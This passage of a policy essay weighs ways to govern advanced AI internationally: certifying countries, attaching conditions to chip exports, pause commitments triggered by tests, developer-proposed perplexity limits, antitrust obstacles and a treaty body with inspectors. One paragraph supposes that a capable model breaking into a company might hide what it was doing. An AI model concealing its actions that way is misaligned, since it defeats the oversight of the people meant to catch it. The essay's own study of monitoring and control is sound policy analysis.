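The defenders have the better case internationally, because the United States rejects any global scheme to govern AI and no draft treaty had the support of both main rivals before the soft measures began. The charge of delay is more plausible within the United States, where legislators had introduced a bill two months before the companies signed the accord, but it remains unproven without evidence that the bill could have passed.

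### When a failure cannot be undone

The ozone hole, Iraq's secret weapons programme and Chernobyl all exposed failures that led to stricter rules. Governments survived these failures with their institutions intact, so they could learn from them. If a regime's first failure had ended civilisation, nobody could have recorded it, so the historical record is bound to make learning from failure look safer than it is.

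AI might still produce many small failures before a large one. Suppose the world has two serious incidents a year, each with a 5 percent chance of being irreversible. The first would probably be reversible and could persuade governments to act. If they then took two and a half years to agree on a limit, about five more incidents would occur, and the chance that none of them was irreversible would be 77 percent. If they took five months, about one more would occur, and the chance would be about 95 percent. Warnings are therefore much more useful to governments that can respond quickly.

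Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. When a model breaks into a company, the victim can complain, but a more capable model might hide what it was doing. People who have noticed and contained a series of incidents could become too confident that they would notice the next one.

Governments have occasionally acted before any failure. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly called on states not to put nuclear weapons into orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967, although no country had stationed such weapons there. But the superpowers gave up very little, because missiles on land and in submarines already met their needs. With AI, governments would have to give up something they badly want before any disaster had made the need clear.

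## Ways to join soft coordination to a binding core

No international body can yet bind the United States and China, but national regulators can fine companies, and the countries that make advanced chips can refuse to sell them. An orchestrator could help them use these powers for a common purpose. In each of the following designs, a body without coercive powers does part of the work and someone else supplies the force:

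| Design | Who verifies | Who enforces | What the soft body adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | National regulators, with international audits | Governments that close their markets to uncertified countries | Common standards and the audits |
| Conditions on chip sales | Exporting governments | The same governments, by refusing to sell | A neutral judgement on who meets the conditions |
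| Commitments with triggers | An agreed tester | The parties, through a response they chose beforehand | Tests, alerts and a register of pledges |
| Developers' own limits | Evaluators inside the companies | Nobody, until a law does | A shared measure |
| Treaty body | International and national inspectors | Member states | Trials and trained staff before the treaty |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

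The least intrusive design leaves inspection to national governments. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. Each government would license large data centres, companies that train advanced models, and any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The organisation would audit whether each government had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. Other countries would refuse to import products made with AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell it chips.

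Aviation already works much this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, but it can't ground a plane. Trager and colleagues explain that the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and that China and the European Union have related policies. In 2021 the American regulator downgraded Mexico's rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation laws and regained the rating in 2023.

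Trager and colleagues want to keep international inspectors out of the most advanced laboratories because the inspectors might spread the techniques they see there. But their arrangement relies on governments to police companies whose success those governments may badly want. An auditor can confirm that a licensing office has competent staff, but would have trouble noticing that the office had ignored one secret project. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so armies and intelligence agencies could continue as before.

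Punishing a violator is costly, and each country would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate. This works well against a small violator. Suppose a country does 60 percent of its trade in AI products with the United States, 25 percent with the European Union and 15 percent with everyone else. It would readily cut off a minor partner to keep the rest. But if the United States left the scheme, the country would have to choose between 60 percent of its trade and 40 percent, and would probably leave too. Its departure would make staying less attractive for others, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could start such a cascade.

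Trade restrictions also depend on being able to stop the product from crossing borders. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights.

### What European and American law could supply

The European Union already has much of the regulatory layer that certification would need. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters. Only the European Commission enforces the rules for these models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

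The Act requires companies to manage serious risks, but it doesn't limit what they may build, and it exempts military AI. Its rules on reporting serious incidents also fit advanced models poorly. LawAI points out that the definition of a serious incident focuses on AI systems, so companies might not have to report one that caused no physical damage. The Commission has tried to narrow this gap by interpreting the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches. An orchestrator could help other countries copy the European rules without their gaps, but the Commission can threaten only companies that want European customers.

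American law matters more for a limit because most leading developers are American. The US government has already shown it can hold back a model without a new statute. In June 2026, it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. But informal requests give an international auditor no rule to assess, and the next administration might not make them.

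By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which had become law. The newsletter Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would require:

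- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

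The MONITOR Act is close to the licensing that Trager and colleagues propose, but approval at release may come too late if a company is already using the model internally. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could see that use, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

Any of these laws would bind American companies whether or not China accepted similar rules, so supporters have to answer the objection that the United States would be slowing down alone. A body that could credibly report what Chinese regulators were doing would help supporters respond, but only if the Chinese government gave it access.

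### Selling chips on conditions

Countries that export chips can pressure a government that doesn't care about access to foreign customers. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands host most of the companies that design advanced AI chips or make the essential parts and machines. These countries could agree to sell only to countries that accept a limit and allow checks on how buyers use the chips.

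The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a precedent for using an informal club to give countries a material reason to accept binding inspections. Exporting countries formed it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but members apply them through their own export laws. In 1992 the group began requiring states without recognised nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material as a condition of supply. But in 2008, after American lobbying, it exempted India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because members valued good relations with India more than a consistent rule.

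Ansari describes a proposal for a similar Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Existing export controls would be a weak foundation for it. They only work if sellers can check how a buyer uses its chips, detect chips diverted through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting computing power elsewhere. Ansari notes that the controls do not provide any of these abilities.

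The exporters' leverage depends on how many chips China can make for itself. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Huawei's chips are less powerful than the best American ones, but growth on this scale would make a refusal to sell less damaging to China.

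Suppose China could buy four units of computing power abroad each year and make one unit at home. Losing foreign supplies would cut its new computing power by 80 percent. If domestic production doubled every year while foreign supplies stayed the same, the loss would fall to 50 percent after two years and 20 percent after four. The threat of a cutoff gives the Chinese government another reason to invest in domestic factories.

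The exporters also have to decide what their restrictions are for. Relaxing them in return for a verified limit would reward restraint, whereas keeping them whatever China did would look like containment. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while holding firm on export controls. That position is consistent if China benefits enough from safety cooperation alone, but it leaves American negotiators with less to offer.

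Relaxing the controls is risky, because China could accept the chips and later break the limit. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep working would reduce this risk, since exporters could disable chips they had already sold by letting the licences expire. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing of this kind among the tools for a "Compute Pause Button". But the Chinese government would be reluctant to build its AI industry on chips that foreigners can disable. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied installing any.

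An orchestrator could define the conditions for chip sales and judge who had met them, so that a refusal to sell would look less like a purely American decision. But it could do little to constrain the United States, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection and could hardly threaten to withhold chips from American developers. Conditions on chip sales are therefore best suited to keeping other countries from starting dangerous projects once the two leading powers have agreed on a limit.

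### Commitments that wait for others

A government may refuse to restrain itself because it fears being the only one to do so. It can instead make a commitment that takes effect only when its rivals make the same one. In the earlier assurance game, where holding back alone was a disaster, a state had to be 90 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it would do so itself. Signing a conditional commitment doesn't carry that risk, because neither state is bound until both have signed. Once the commitment takes effect, each still needs to know that the other is complying.

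The Kyoto Protocol used such a condition, and its history shows that a reluctant country can demand concessions when an agreement cannot take effect without it. The protocol could come into force only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised ones that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol needed Russia's ratification to take effect, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

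The leaders of three major AI developers have already said they would slow down or pause if others did so on terms that everyone could verify. An orchestrator could turn these loose statements into identical written pledges, keep a register of them and announce when enough parties had signed. The register would mainly show who was refusing to sign. The orchestrator should not treat a signature as strong evidence of good faith, because a company can safely promise to stop if it expects a rival never to agree.

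### Pausing when a model fails a test

Evidence of danger can also trigger a commitment. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses the relevant work and alerts the others, which also pause. They resume only after studying the problem and putting safeguards in place. The proposal describes four versions. In the weakest, developers act voluntarily under public pressure. In another, they agree with one another to pause, and in a third, they all use the same auditor. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

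A collective pause partly solves the problem of stopping alone, because a developer that reports a dangerous result stops its rivals too. But the leading developer has the most to lose from a pause, and it will often be the first to build a model that might fail. A company that is behind could have an incentive to favor a pause, since it could catch up if it found a way to keep working on something the rules did not cover.

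The tests also have to be accurate. Suppose eight developers each test four models a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2 percent of the time. The chance of at least one needless pause in a year is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48 percent. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm each failure would cut this to about 1 percent. But if each test catches 80 percent of dangerous models, only 64 percent would fail both. The parties could avoid some of this trade-off by pausing the suspect model after the first failed test and everyone else's work only after the second.

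Tests may also miss the danger completely. Al Ramiah and colleagues object that dangerous-capability tests cannot account for unknown ways a model might fail. They prefer a compute threshold as the trigger, lowered when broader tests show that models are reaching the same performance with less compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold for close oversight and let an international network of AI institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

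*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues against waiting for a dangerous test result before acting. Once a company has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe when run, governments would have to control every copy as well as new training. The paper also warns that delay allows chips to spread. This is a strong argument against using tests as the only trigger, but a weaker one against using them to add restrictions to an existing limit.

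Whatever the trigger, the parties should agree beforehand on what happens next. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, if another party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and sanctions returned the next month over Russian and Chinese objections. The procedure overcame the veto, but no government used it successfully until six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019.

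A similar AI agreement could require all parties to suspend their largest training runs after a confirmed alert and resume them only when each of the main rivals agreed. An orchestrator could rehearse the suspension with harmless alerts so that companies knew whom to call and what to switch off, but it could not stop a party from ignoring a real alert.

### Limits proposed by the developers

Several AI companies have asked for limits. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a possible slowdown (Fortune, 2026). Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

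In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a three-step plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would then manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

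Two months later, Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the most advanced development more generally. He says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has taken first steps to follow the other principles voluntarily.

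OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

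A speed limit slows everyone but tends to preserve the leader's advantage, whereas a ceiling stops the leader first and lets others catch up until somebody lifts it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to choose the limit, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

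#### Why perplexity is hard to use as a limit

Perplexity is easy to calculate from the probability p that a model assigns to each token in a text. It equals e raised to the average of −log p, which is called the log-perplexity. A perfect predictor would score 1. A perplexity limit would forbid companies from training models that score below an agreed number.

Comparing companies is harder because their models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with values of −log p that add up to 200. If one divides the passage into 250 pieces and the other into 200, the first averages 0.8 per piece, for a perplexity of about 2.2, and the second averages 1, for a perplexity of about 2.7. The second would seem further from the limit although it was no less capable. Evaluators could correct this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead.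 They would also need to test every model on the same text, whereas OpenAI's published figures use its own private code.

In his December article on pacing, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A company could keep its base model just above the permitted score and then make it far more capable in later training.

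A limit would also give companies a reason to want poor scores, and anyone can make a model predict text badly. Evaluators can normally expect companies, which want to score well, to submit their best models. Under a limit, evaluators would have to know which models a company had trained and which it used for its most important work. Embedded evaluators might find out, but a company that had admitted them voluntarily could ask them to leave.

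The network of government AI institutes could keep a secret, regularly updated collection of texts and pair perplexity on those texts with tests of practical abilities. This would give companies a common measure, at least outside China, but would not give anyone the power to punish them. Until governments turn the proposals into law, a company that wants to exceed the limit can withdraw.

#### The competition-law problem

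Companies that agree to slow down may also break the law. American antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. Courts judge others by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to delay better products could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause.

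Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution may also deter companies from more modest cooperation, such as sharing information or testing models together, even when this would clearly be beneficial. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could restore and update the guidance they withdrew in 2024. They could make clear that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Congress could also create safe harbours for certain kinds of cooperation.

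Amodei wants an American antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to decide together how fast to innovate could use the same meetings to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. An American waiver would also leave the antitrust question open in Europe, where, as Constantin points out, companies have nobody to ask for one.

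A government could avoid most of the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring with one another. A public body could also collect confidential data from each developer and publish only the combined results, so rivals would not need to exchange their plans. An orchestrator could usefully do this before a law is passed, but it would first need approval from the competition authorities.

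### A treaty body with its own inspectors

Model treaties for AI have existed since at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* drew on nuclear and chemical agreements to draft a moratorium on dangerous AI. A treaty body could check national regulators directly, without relying on a company's invitation.

If Martin and Kelly are right that outsiders can audit how companies develop and deploy advanced AI, a treaty body could begin by auditing known developers. This would require fewer powers than searching a country for hidden chips, but it would be less useful against a secret state project.

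The 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, is designed for that harder problem. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would run the inspections and could revise many definitions, but any council member could veto its changes. Owners could keep at most the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

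That number is very low because 16 hidden chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft starts to require approval, in 18 days. They would take about five years to reach the draft's absolute limit of 10²⁴, but the drafters cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. After two years of such progress, the hidden chips could produce in under seven months what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft therefore restricts research as well, which the drafters admit would normally be a bad idea.

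A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The drafters acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to deter, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

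#### What soft governance would have to prepare

The draft would need a great deal of preparation, and its appendices describe steps governments could take before agreeing on limits. They could begin by tracking chips, funding trial inspections that use satellite data, training experts and setting up hotlines. The United States and China might then make confidential annual disclosures about their most important AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before major training runs. They would test ways of checking chip use and negotiate the limits only after that. The drafters present this as one possible path, not a recommendation.

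By December 2026 the two governments had agreed on an incident channel but had not announced any exchange of chip records or notice of training runs. An orchestrator could design the forms, organise the trials and help train inspectors from both countries, but it could not replace compulsory declarations with voluntary ones. The drafters expect some owners to refuse, and think each country would assume the other was hiding chips even if both said they had declared everything.

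The gradual path also conflicts with the drafters' own warning about delay. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rate they cite, a limit set after two years of building confidence would have to be nine times lower to provide the same protection. Countries might also build secret facilities in the meantime. Preparatory steps are therefore most useful if they can run in parallel, with chip-monitoring trials starting before the first data exchange ends.

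#### Feasibility and concentrated power

The most obvious objection to such a treaty is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants it. The drafters said in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and Trump's continuing opposition to global rules suggests that this has not changed enough. The drafters answer that leaders would act if they understood the danger. But leaders could take the danger seriously and still doubt that inspectors would find every hidden project, or fear that their rival would leave the agreement when it suited them.

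A treaty body would also struggle to enforce the rules against its founders. It could help them apply sanctions or export controls to a smaller country, but neither the United States nor China would vote to punish itself. If one of them cheated, the other would have to respond with its own economic or military power, or by resuming the race.

Other critics worry about how much power the treaty would create. Governments would track chips and researchers, and two countries would control changes to rules that affected everyone. An authoritarian government might use the research restrictions as an excuse to watch its scientists. The drafters reply that without a treaty, a company could build a superintelligence controlled by only one to ten people. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely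 and can be controlled, and it doesn't show why countries outside the council should accept its decisions.

An advisory body open to all countries could make the arrangement less one-sided. It could publish independent assessments of whether the restrictions were still necessary, hear complaints about surveillance and propose benefits for countries that gave up AI projects. The council could ignore its advice, but would have to do so in public.
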